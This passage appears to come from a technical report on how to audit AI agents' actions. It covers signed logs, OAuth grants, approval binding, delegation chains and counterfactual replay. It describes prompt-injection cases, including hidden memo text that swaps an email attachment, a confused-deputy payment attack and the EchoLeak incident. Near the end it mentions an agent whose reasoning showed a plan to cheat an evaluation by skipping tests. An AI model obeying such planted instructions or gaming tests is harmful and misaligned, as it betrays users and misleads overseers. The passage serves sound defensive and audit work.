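ab = hash(a, b), cd = hash(c, d), root = hash(ab, cd)

To prove that the second entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the entry and the values a and cd. The auditor computes b from the entry, then ab, then the root, and compares it with a root obtained earlier. This is an *inclusion proof*. It does not reveal the content of the other entries, and doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A *consistency proof* similarly shows that an older version of the log is the unchanged beginning of the newer one. Transparency logs are public, append-only logs that offer both proofs. The best-known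 example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that identify websites.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, applies the technique to agents on personal computers, where no outside provider keeps a log. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware, and built a program called PunkGo to keep one. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof consists of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, the proof for that entry failed.

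A user with administrator rights can stop PunkGo, change the entries and rebuild the whole tree. PunkGo can export signed roots, but these help in a dispute between the user and, say, a bank only if somebody else holds them.

The program also relies on the agent's account. The agent runs a command itself and then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format but doesn't check that they correspond to real content. Zhang acknowledges that the log records what agents claim to have done.

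In Zhang's proofs, a log is "complete" if it has an entry for every action that reaches the program and passes its permission and budget checks. In one test of 20 actions, the program rejected five for exceeding the agent's permissions and logged none of them, so an auditor looking for attempted violations would not have found these five in the log.

### Finding one entry and finding all of them

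An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in a log, but not that a search has returned every matching entry. Suppose an auditor asks a public log for all records of the document agent's emails in March and receives ten, each with a valid proof. As Figuera points out, the log could contain twenty such records, and the ten would still pass every check.

The log's operator may be withholding entries, but there are also innocent explanations. Logs often use a separate index for searches, and the index may not cover the field the auditor is using. The auditor may also have searched the wrong log. Figuera describes three remedies.

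One is a signed exhaustive answer, in which the log's operator states that these ten are all the matching entries among the first N. If someone later finds an eleventh, with a proof that it was among those N, the proof and the signed answer together show that the answer was false. The auditor can therefore hold the operator to its answer, but someone still has to find the missing entry.

The auditor can also download the full log and search it locally. If the root recomputed from the downloaded entries matches a root from an independent source, the download is complete. For a large public log, this takes a lot of bandwidth and computation.

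The remaining option is to use several independent logs. The writer submits each entry to all of them and the auditor searches them all, so a single dishonest operator cannot hide an entry. This works only if the writer set it up before the dispute and submitted every entry to every log.

None of the three remedies can find an email that nobody reported to any log.

### What hardware attestation adds

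Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the computer's administrator. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware, so that an outsider can check that a particular published version is running.

Attestation would address the assumption that Hua and colleagues had to make, because an outsider could verify that the software recording the audit log is unmodified instead of trusting the provider. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes attestation for the gateway through which an agent calls its tools, but leaves it to future work, as Zhang does for PunkGo. Attestation would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible, since an attacker might steal an attestation key or act outside the protected area.

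Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether its inputs were true. If the mail tool returned "sent" after the gateway had refused the message, an attested harness would log "sent", as its published code prescribes. Running PunkGo in a protected area could stop an administrator from rebuilding the tree, but it would still store the agent's unverified reports.

Whether the effect occurred is also a separate question. An attested mail gateway provides better evidence of this than an attested harness because the message passes through it. But its records cannot show what happened after the recipient's server accepted the message, or that the agent had no other way to send the document.

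### How far a signed log is enough

The best argument for relying on a signed log with outside checkpoints is that the harness writes the log before anyone knows there will be a dispute. An operator that commits to each entry within seconds would have to falsify entries in advance, without knowing which ones will matter. It would also have to change the software, which is harder to hide than editing a database row. Once the operator has signed an entry that shows an email sent without a grant, it cannot easily disown that entry. All this takes little time and storage. In tests with synthetic events, *Agent Flight Recorder* needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

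This is a good argument for disputes about entries that exist, particularly when an entry counts against the operator who signed it. It is much weaker when the operator relies on the log to show that something did *not* happen. The claim "A person approves every external email" is false if the agent sent one unapproved email that its log omits, and the signatures on the other entries don't show whether it did. Zhao gives the same reply and supports it with a formal proof. The point about timing doesn't help either, because omissions require no foresight. For example, the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records were left out simply because of how its developers had written it.

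Certificate Transparency has been useful even though its logs do not check whether a certificate's content is correct. Chrome and Safari reject website certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A recipient's mail server makes no such check on an agent's email, but a firm could make its own gateway block any external email without a matching log entry. The log would then contain an entry for every email that left through the gateway, although the harness would still be the only source for who had asked for it.

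## What shows that an action was authorised

If someone asks whether alvarez authorised an email, the firm could cite the agent's working mail account, a click in the chat window, or an entry in the authorization server's log. Each proves something different, although people call any of them an authorisation.

### Identity, access, grant, confirmation and intention

*Identity* concerns who acted and for whom. Software establishes it by authentication, for example by checking that an agent holds a certain private key. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that it may do what it requests. One action can also involve several identities. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, distinguishes the human principal, the service account whose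 credentials the agent uses, and the individual agent session. If the gateway's log contains only the service account, an auditor cannot tell from it which user the agent was acting for when it sent an email.

*Technical access* is what the agent can do. The document agent, for example, can email any address. A valid credential shows that the mail service would accept the agent's request, even if the firm allows the agent to write to only one lawyer. Permission for one step also doesn't cover the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a document but has no authority to transmit it.

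A *grant* from the authorization server has a stated scope and period. Zhou and Zhang describe it as part of the user's authority, within the limits of the organisation's policy. Alvarez therefore can't use a grant to let the agent do something the firm forbids.

A *confirmation*, by contrast, is only a click or reply in the agent's own interface.

*Intention* is what alvarez wanted to happen, and no record contains it directly. Surapani and colleagues write that cryptography can prove that the holder of a key signed something, but not that a person understood and intended the specific effect.

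These can differ, as a second email in Zhao's example shows. On 6 March, after a confirmation in the chat window, the document agent sends this email (tx-23), with an attachment, to an outside press address.

| | Email tx-19, 4 March | Email tx-23, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent log names the agent and alvarez | Agent log names the agent and alvarez |
| Technical access | Gateway delivered the message | Gateway delivered the message |
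| Grant | Server log shows that alvarez approved g-5531 for this recipient and file | Server log contains no grant that covers it |
| Confirmation | None in the agent log | Agent log contains a click under alvarez's account |
| Intention | No record | No record |

The gateway treated both emails alike, and the agent log contains some sign of approval for each, but only tx-19 has an approval that somebody other than the agent's side recorded. For tx-23, alvarez may have clicked deliberately and wanted the press to have the file, but a click does not meet policy P-7's requirement for a grant.

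### How a user grants permission through OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind most web pages that ask a user to let one service access an account at another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Kasselman and colleagues apply the same procedure to agents. For the email example it would go as follows:

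1. The agent sends alvarez's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain access.
2. Alvarez logs in to the server, preferably with a passkey (a signing key kept on the user's own device), and approves the request there.
3. The server sends an authorization code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
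5. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and decides whether to send the email.

Alvarez and the agent authenticate separately, and neither needs the other's credentials. The authorization server takes part in both steps, so its log can link a particular person's approval to a particular agent without relying on anyone on the agent's side to confirm the link.

The token contains the terms of the permission. In the email example, its main fields might be these:

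| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The program that may use the token | The document agent |
| Subject | The person on whose behalf it acts | alvarez |
| Audience | The service that should accept the token | The firm's mail service |
| Scope | The kind of access | Send email |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | 10:12 on 4 March |

Some tokens carry the authorization server's signature, and the mail service can check these on its own. Others are meaningless strings, and the mail service has to ask the authorization server what they stand for. An auditor should not expect to find either kind of token in the mail service's log. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging only an identifier or a hash of the token, so the authorization server's record is usually the main evidence of what the token allowed.

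A valid token does not always mean that a person approved anything. An agent can obtain one with its own credentials, without involving a user. The mail service might accept such a token, but P-7 excludes it. The auditor therefore has to check both whether the token was valid and how the agent obtained it.

Ordinary scopes are also too broad to settle most disputes. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients. A grant with the scope "send email" would cover both tx-19 and tx-23. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, lets a program use structured details to request permission for a specific transaction. Grant g-5531 has to be this specific because P-7 requires it to name the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

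### AIMS and its minimum audit record

Kasselman and colleagues' overall model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. Their draft reached version 03 in July 2026. According to its IETF page, WIMSE, the working group on the identity of software workloads, has adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it. Zhao quotes version 00 of the new draft, from September, in which the sentence on confirmations has the same wording as in July. The text is still a work in progress and may change.

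Some agents pause and ask the user to approve a step. The draft states that these interactions "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The developer must link them to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. For tx-23, the agent could have asked the server for approval after the click at 15:40, and the server could have sent a notification to alvarez's phone. If alvarez had approved the request there, that would have created a grant. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when an agent finds it needs approval in the middle of a task, and that the protocol may need more design work.

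This strictness is needed because the agent's side controls the chat window. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes two conditions for an approval to protect an action. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that then runs. A click in the chat window fails the first condition because the software that requests the approval also displays the question and stores the answer.

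AIMS also sets a minimum for what each audit event must record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system on whose behalf it acted, if there was one
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or remedial step, with its cause

Zhao points out that this list omits the effect-setting arguments. A record could meet the minimum and show that the document agent asked to send an email for alvarez at 10:02:14, and that the server allowed it, without containing the recipient or the file. An auditor could not apply P-7 to that record. AIMS separately requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, and a firm that takes this requirement seriously would log the arguments too. But a firm that treats the seven items as a checklist could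 leave the arguments out.

### Tying an approval to exact arguments

Banks have dealt with a similar problem in remote payments. Kodathala and colleagues cite European rules that require the code approving a payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code, so an approval for €50 to one shop cannot be used to pay €500 to another.

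For an email, the grant can contain the recipient's address and the hash of the attachment. If the agent replaced the file after alvarez approved it, this hash will not match the one in the gateway's log. This check covers only the arguments in the grant. P-7 includes the recipient and the attachment but not the message text, so an agent could paste confidential material into the body and stay within its grant.

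*Approve What, Exactly?* also describes a gateway, out of the agent's reach, that applies this to any tool call. The gateway writes the call in a standard form, computes its hash and displays the call on the user's phone. A passkey on the phone signs the hash, and the gateway carries out only the stored call. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses a similar single-use signature that covers one action. *SUDP* (2026) also takes the credential away from the agent. A separate custodian would hold the mail password, check the user's signature on one operation and then perform it.

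A signature of this kind lets outsiders check the approval with the user's public key. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify. In eight of the systems, they could also test whether the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved, and in four of those it could.

#### Permits and closure records

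*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a pair of records as a companion to AIMS. Before sending a request, the authorising platform signs a *Permit* containing the agent's identity, the tool, the decision, the time and a hash of the request. A *Closure Record* then stores a hash of the request that the platform sent. If the hashes match, the platform sent the request it had authorised.

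In the email example, the request would include the recipient and the attachment, so the Permit would fill the gap in the AIMS minimum. An auditor would also need a readable copy of the request, because a hash does not reveal the recipient. The hash covers only the body of a web request, and the firm would need to add another signature to cover the destination and headers. Both hashes come from the sending side, so a match between them cannot show what the mail gateway received.

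A more basic gap is that a Permit may not show who gave permission. The field for the person the agent acts for is optional, and Munoz's reference implementation leaves it empty. A Permit from that implementation could prove that the platform allowed the email without showing that alvarez was involved.

#### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in 2025, uses signed permissions called mandates for purchases. A cart mandate covers one specific basket of goods at a stated price. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, under which the agent may buy something later. Kodathala and colleagues list the protocol among existing designs that tie an approval to the details of an action.

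With a cart mandate, an auditor can compare the charge with the basket item by item, but with an open mandate, the auditor can check only whether the purchase met the conditions. If a buyer allowed any flight to Rome under €200, the signed mandate would support buying a 5 a.m. departure that the buyer would never have chosen.

#### What the approver saw

A passkey signs a hash but does not display what the hash represents, so the user relies on the text on the screen. If the agent wrote that text, it might name only one recipient of an email when the call contains two, and the user's signature would cover both.

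Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the approval text matters by using 15 language models as automated approvers. When the agent wrote the text, the models caught 30% of harmful requests. When trusted software generated it from the call, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how carefully a person would read either text.

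Showing the request on a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The phone is still useful to an auditor because it provides the signature. An auditor should also ask for a copy of the text the approver saw, since the signature alone does not show whether that text was accurate.

### Approving each action or a bounded batch

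Approval of each action gives the auditor the clearest match, with one decision for every email, but it also produces many requests. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls per minute, and that people reviewing them start to approve without reading or give up on oversight. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue". Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's proposals too readily, makes it worse, because an agent that has been right fifty times does not seem to need checking.

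The grant log looks the same whether or not the approver read the attachment. If it contains 300 approvals within ten minutes, each may be a valid grant, but together they are poor evidence that anybody reviewed the emails. The time between a request and its approval can also indicate whether anyone reviewed it, since two seconds is too short to read a forty-page contract.

An agent can also exploit human approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven systems for a limit on the number of requests within a run, and found that none had one. Their own design does have limits, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time.

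P-7 therefore allows batch approval. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, and a person approves the list once. The auditor can still match each delivered file with a hash on the list, so the evidence is as exact as with individual approvals, and alvarez makes one decision instead of twenty. But the agent must have all the documents ready before the approval. If it later corrects a typing error in one of them, the hash changes and that document needs a new approval.

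A looser kind of batch sets limits without listing the items, for example "any document in this folder, to this lawyer, until Friday". Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization envelope* for a permission that states the allowed operations, objects, recipients, period and depth of delegation in a form a machine can check. The limits also need to cover totals, because an agent that may spend up to €100 at a time can spend €5,000 in fifty steps if nothing limits the total.

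Limits in ordinary language are easier to write but harder to audit because, as South and colleagues point out, two readers may understand "sensitive data" differently. They suggest that users describe the limits in their own words, a language model turns the description into formal rules, and the users check and approve the rules. Their example is an agent that may read and write one project's directories but not its financial folders. They also recommend basing the rules on resources rather than tasks, because it is easier to list a system's folders than all the steps that "draft a financial report" might involve. For an auditor, the approved rules are the permission, and the original description is at most evidence of what the user meant by them.

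Surapani and colleagues would require fresh human approval only for high-risk actions, such as external messages, payments and deletions, and let narrow permissions cover routine reading. For P-7, approving a listed batch seems the best compromise when the documents already exist. Individual approval makes more sense for an unusual recipient, such as the press address in tx-23.

### From the user to a sub-agent

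South and colleagues define *authenticated delegation* by what a third party can verify. An outside service should be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. They propose three linked tokens:

- an ID token for the user, from the provider that handles the user's login
- an agent-ID token, which describes the agent and can include its limitations
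- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to both of the others

The delegation token also states the scope and the expiry, or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn it. A mail gateway that received all three tokens could keep its own record that alvarez had delegated this task to the document agent. At present it may be able to identify only a service account.

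The description of the agent can matter too. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, but the credentials don't show this, so the portal gives it a case that includes a video assessment. The resulting diagnosis doesn't take the video into account. An agent-ID token could have led the portal to request a human review.

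Authorisation is harder to show when the agent delegates in turn. For example, the document agent might ask a search sub-agent to find the latest version of a contract, and the sub-agent might then call a file tool. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes *full delegation*, in which an agent may do anything the delegator may do, from *scoped delegation*, in which it receives only some of the delegator's permissions. In *group delegation*, several people have to approve. The search sub-agent needs only a scoped delegation to read one folder.

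Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, expresses this formally. The principal behind an action is a chain

Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩

in which each link contains an identity, a set of permissions Kᵢ, the time of the delegation and its lifetime. No link may pass on more than it has:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

The permissions that count at the end of the chain are those that every link holds and that have not expired:

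K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

In the example, the sets might be:

- alvarez: read all client folders, email any outside address
- document agent: read folder A, email the outside lawyer
- search sub-agent: read folder A

The intersection contains only "read folder A". If someone takes over the search sub-agent, it still cannot email anything, provided that the mail tool checks the whole chain. Each delegator signs its own step, so the sub-agent cannot add a permission unnoticed. A delegation cannot expire later than the one above it.

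Ordinary OAuth preserves less of this. When one program passes a task to another, it can exchange its token for a new one. Tallam argues that the new token can identify the original user without showing who passed the authority along, and that its scope may exceed what a party in between had. The standard for token exchange has a field for earlier actors, but services may consider only the current one when they decide on access. An auditor would probably need the authorization server's record of every exchange to rebuild the chain of delegation.

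### Acting for someone and impersonating them

An agent acts *for* alvarez if the record shows both of them, as when an OAuth token lists the agent as the client and alvarez as the subject. The agent *impersonates* alvarez if it logs in with alvarez's password or works in a browser where alvarez is already signed in, because the service's record then shows only alvarez.

Impersonation prevents the auditor from distinguishing the agent's actions from a person's, even if it is otherwise harmless and alvarez asked for it. If the agent had its own identity at the gateway, for instance, the auditor could tell whether the agent or a person had sent the unlogged fourth email.

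Shared accounts cause the reverse problem. If ten employees use agents that all send email from one service account, the record shows that some agent acted but not for whom. Kasselman and colleagues advise against permanent access keys partly for this reason, since anyone who holds such a key can use it and the key doesn't identify them. Surapani and colleagues add that shared keys are also used by "shadow agents", which employees set up without telling the organisation. The services that these agents contact accept the key as valid, and nobody can attribute the action afterwards.

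### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The person behind the trick does not need any access of their own. Surapani and colleagues describe how this can happen with agents:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains text that asks for a payment.
3. The agent treats this text as part of its task and passes it to a finance sub-agent, without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading.
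4. The finance sub-agent has a valid credential for payments and uses it.
5. The payment service checks the credential and carries out the payment.

Every login in this sequence is genuine. The payment service identifies the program that is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's message.

Tallam argues that narrowing permissions rules out the confused deputy by construction. That would work in this case because the user delegated only permission to read, so the finance sub-agent could not have acquired permission to pay, whatever the message contained. But narrowing helps only if some link in the chain lacks a permission the action requires. Suppose alvarez has allowed the document agent to send anything in folder A to the outside lawyer, and hidden text in a document leads it to send the wrong contract. Every link holds the necessary permission, so the chain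 looks correct. Permission to send only one file would have prevented this, unless alvarez had also approved the wrong file.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information from authority. An agent may rely on a company directory for the lawyer's address, but the directory cannot authorise the agent to send anyone a document. A record of where each argument came from would help an auditor apply this distinction, but a record of permissions alone usually does not include that information.

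### Permission that ends midway

An agent may work for hours, and its permission can lapse in that time. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may still be valid after the agent has finished the task the user approved it for, and that a call that was proper as the first step may be improper as the fiftieth. Zhou and Zhang add that a sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, and that someone may withdraw approval for a message while it is waiting in a queue.

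Suppose alvarez had withdrawn grant g-5531 at 10:02:13, two seconds after approving it and two seconds before the gateway delivered the email. If the mail service checks only the token's signature and expiry, it accepts the message. If it queries the authorization server each time, the response shows that the grant is no longer active. AIMS relies on short-lived tokens and on signals that notify services of a withdrawal, which they must enforce "without undue delay". To judge the email, an auditor would need to know when alvarez withdrew the grant, when the mail service received notice of the withdrawal, and when the message left, and these times may come from three different clocks.

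Tallam's model evaluates each delegation against the permissions the delegator had when making it. If alvarez loses access to folder A in the afternoon, a delegation from that morning stays valid until it expires. To limit the damage, the model requires every delegation to expire and long tasks to renew their permissions at intervals, with a record of each renewal.

Withdrawing authority is also less clear-cut when several users share a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, which removes one link between two parties and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid path leads to it. This avoids interrupting other people's work, but an auditor who finds that the search sub-agent still had access to folder A at noon must ask whose delegation it was using.

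### Which links get lost

The gaps described above occur at different points between the user and the tool.

| Link | What often gets lost | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Whether a person approved anything outside the chat window | A grant in the authorization server's log |
| Approval to tool call | The exact recipient, file or amount | A signed hash of the arguments, with a readable copy |
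| Agent to sub-agent | The limits of the task and the agents in between | A signed entry for each delegation |
| Sub-agent to tool | The person behind the credential | A token that names both the agent and the user |
| Approval to time of use | Whether anyone had withdrawn the permission | Timed entries for each withdrawal and its enforcement |

Surapani and colleagues found that the cloud permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which kinds of tool an agent may use. But the agent's credential does not show which user's task justifies a call, and the service that receives the call gets the agent's identity without the scope that a person delegated to the agent. Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They consider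 such untraceable actions more dangerous than actions without any credential, because the untraceable ones pass every check and look legitimate.

Tallam proposes an evidence record that would keep most of these links together:

e = ⟨Π, D, C, R, χ, μ⟩

Π is the full chain of delegation, and D is the decision, including any change the system made to the request. C contains the policy clauses behind the decision. R shows whether each part of the system that had to enforce the decision did so. χ contains the correlation identifiers, and μ is the cryptographic protection against later changes. For tx-19, the record would contain the chain from alvarez to the document agent, the decision to allow the email, the relevant clause of P-7, a report from each enforcement point, the label tx-19 and a signature.

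Including Π is the main advance over the AIMS minimum, which requires only the agent and the user, not anyone in between. The identifiers in χ also show an auditor which related records should exist, so the auditor does not mistake a missing record for a step that never happened. Tallam tested this on a thousand simulated workflows by withholding some records. The reconstruction always included every action the workflow had taken, but it could also include actions that had not occurred.

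These tests used synthetic data and no live agent. The design also relies on one central component to make every decision and sign the record of it, so an email the agent sends by another route leaves no evidence record.

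## What shows that an instruction caused an action

Hidden text in a document can lead an agent to send the wrong file even when every permission is valid. To find out whether this happened, an auditor needs to know what caused the agent's choice, and most logs record only part of that.

One event can come before another, supply data to it, or affect whether it happens. Suppose the document agent reads a memo, looks up an address in the company directory, and then sends an email. Both steps came before the email. The directory also supplied data if the address in the recipient field came from there. The memo affected whether the email was sent if the agent would have sent a different email, or none, without the memo.

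An event can supply data for an action without changing what the agent does. If alvarez's request also contained the address, the agent would have written to the same person without the directory. Other events can change the action even though none of their text appears in the tool call. For example, a sentence in the memo such as "always use the latest version" may change which file the agent attaches.

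Counting how often two things occur together doesn't show that one caused the other either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, looked at 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the malicious content had reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file. But 84.6% of the tasks were set up to deliver the attack that way, so the high share doesn't show that service responses are more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data did not show a difference in either direction.

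### What traces and provenance graphs record

A correlation identifier such as tx-19 links the records of one action but does not show what led to it.

Tracing tools for web services, such as Jaeger and Zipkin, record each operation as a *span*, with its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its *parent span*, the operation that started it. The document agent's run could be the parent of two child spans, one for reading the memo and one for sending the email. The trace would show that the run started both operations and that the reading came first, but not whether the memo influenced the email.

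A *provenance graph* shows which operations used or produced which data. An edge from the memo to a model call means the memo was part of the model's input. Such an edge is less informative for a language model than for ordinary software, because the model receives its whole context at every step. If the agent has read thirty documents, all thirty may have an edge to the email.

| Record | What it shows about the email | What it leaves open |
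|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | These entries concern tx-19 | What led to tx-19 |
| Parent and child spans | The run started both the reading and the sending | Whether the reading affected the sending |
| Provenance graph | The memo was in the model's input | Whether the model would have acted differently without it |

Nian and colleagues likewise note that traces in general record what each step did but not what it relied on, so the auditor has to infer the dependencies. In *AgentTrace*, Wang (2026) builds what he calls a causal graph from an agent system's logs. Of its edges, 61% connect consecutive actions by one agent, 27% connect a sent message to its receipt, and 12% connect the production of data to its use. The graph helps find candidate causes, but none of these edges records a test of whether one step affected another.

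### The wrong attachment under a valid grant

Suppose alvarez's grant again covers sending the outside lawyer anything in folder A, and alvarez asks the document agent to send the signed contract. While looking for the contract, the agent opens a memo from a supplier. The memo contains an instruction, in hidden text, to attach the firm's price list instead. The price list is also in folder A, so the agent attaches it, and the gateway delivers the email.

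The agent's authority to send this email came from alvarez through the authorization server. The choice of attachment came from whoever wrote the hidden text, which reached the model's input through the memo and the search tool. The two chains meet only in the agent. Because the supplier had no authority to grant, an auditor who traces the permissions back will never find the supplier.

Alvarez's request was also a cause, because without it the agent would not have sent any email. The auditor therefore has to say which aspect of the action needs explaining. The request explains why the agent sent an email at all, and the memo may explain why it attached the price list rather than the contract.

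EchoLeak, a real vulnerability, worked in a similar way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

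### Rerunning the decision

The most direct test is *counterfactual replay*, which means rerunning the agent from a point before the action with one thing changed. For the price list, it could work like this:

1. The auditor restores the agent and its files to the moment before it chose the attachment.
2. A dummy replaces the mail tool, so that no rerun sends a real email.
3. The auditor runs the agent 20 times with the memo in its input.
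4. The auditor runs it another 20 times without the memo and compares the results.

Suppose the agent attaches the price list in 18 of 20 reruns with the memo and in 1 of 20 without it. This is good evidence that, under these conditions, the memo makes the wrong attachment much more likely. Each set of 20 reruns gives only a rough rate, but the 95% intervals, about 68–99% with the memo and 0–25% without it, are far apart.

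If the true rates were 90% and 5%, then at least (90 − 5) / 90, or about 94%, of the wrong emails sent with the memo present would not have been sent without it. The disputed email could still be one that would have been sent anyway. The result also doesn't show who wrote the hidden sentence, or whether that sentence or another part of the memo made the difference. To test whether the sentence made the difference, the auditor needs a third set of reruns with only that sentence removed.

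*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against hidden instructions, varies the user's request as well. It compares four conditions, combining either the original request or a neutral substitute with retrieved content that is either unchanged or stripped of instructions. If the agent still tries to access the price list when a neutral substitute replaces alvarez's request, the memo is probably the cause.

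#### Random sampling

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may act differently on the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs the agent forward many times and reports a distribution of outcomes. It also points out that changing one step makes the agent make every later random choice afresh, so a different ending may have little to do with the change. The effect can be large. In an experiment with a web-browsing agent, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action the agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs.

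A comparison is easier to interpret if it stops at the disputed decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model sees, and samples several actions from each version. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly deletes one document at a time from the search results, but lets the agent continue from there.

An auditor can examine the disputed case more closely by reusing the randomness from the original run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a system that saves the random values behind the agent's word choices and applies them again to an edited prompt. The operator has to arrange this in advance, and a customer of a hosted model may have no access to those values.

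#### Changed models and environments

The reruns should use the same model version, harness, files, tool responses and user instructions as the original run. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. Zhu and Cai describe the harness as part of the causal system, because different commands or feedback can change what an agent does even with the same model.

Even an apparently exact copy of the environment can be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. To rule out variation from a model, they let a fixed program choose the actions. They restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had matching hashes but did not include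 the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

An auditor who compares the reruns only with one another would miss a mismatch with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to measure how often an unedited rerun matches the original, and found no existing replay method that reports this rate. In the email example, the reruns with the memo partly serve as this check. If the agent had attached the price list in only 2 of those 20 reruns, either the original email was an unlikely event or the auditor had failed to restore the conditions that produced it.

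Reruns can also measure only part of a suspected cause's effect if it has already changed the environment. If the hidden text first made the agent rename the price list "signed contract", deleting the text from the model's input leaves the misleading name in place, so the reruns measure only the effect that doesn't depend on the new name. To measure the whole effect, the auditor has to start before the renaming or change the name back.

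### Joint causes and backup causes

Removing one suspected cause at a time can mislead when several causes interact. Suppose hidden text appears in two files. In one version of the case, each file contains the full instruction to attach the price list, so either is enough and the other is a backup. In another version, one file tells the agent to attach whatever the index lists as current, and the other is an index that lists the price list. Here the agent needs both. The numbers are again invented:

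| Files in the agent's input | Wrong attachment, backup causes | Wrong attachment, joint causes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Only the first | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Only the second | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Both | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

When the two files are backup causes, removing either one from the full set changes nothing, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that neither caused the wrong emails. When they are joint causes, removing either one prevents nearly all the wrong emails, so each seems responsible for the whole effect.

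Some methods divide the effect among the causes using *Shapley values*, which average the difference each cause makes over every possible order of adding them. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), *Causal Agent Replay* uses such a decomposition to detect redundancy and synergy. But the final shares alone can't distinguish the two, because each file gets half of the 17 extra wrong emails in both columns. The auditor should therefore also ask for the result of each combination.

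Interacting causes seem to be common in systems with several agents. *Aegis* (2025) corrupted agents to make such systems fail. In one framework, it targeted an average of 3.6 agents to cause a failure. In another, only 34.1% of the planned corruptions led to a failure, which may mean that other agents corrected the errors. In live systems, several parts may also have changed at about the same time. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents in production. Its reruns vary the model, instructions and tools separately where it can, and it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" when they cannot isolate a cause.

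### The model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness may save this text. If the document agent's reasoning includes "the memo says to attach the price list", an investigator has a good lead. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests.

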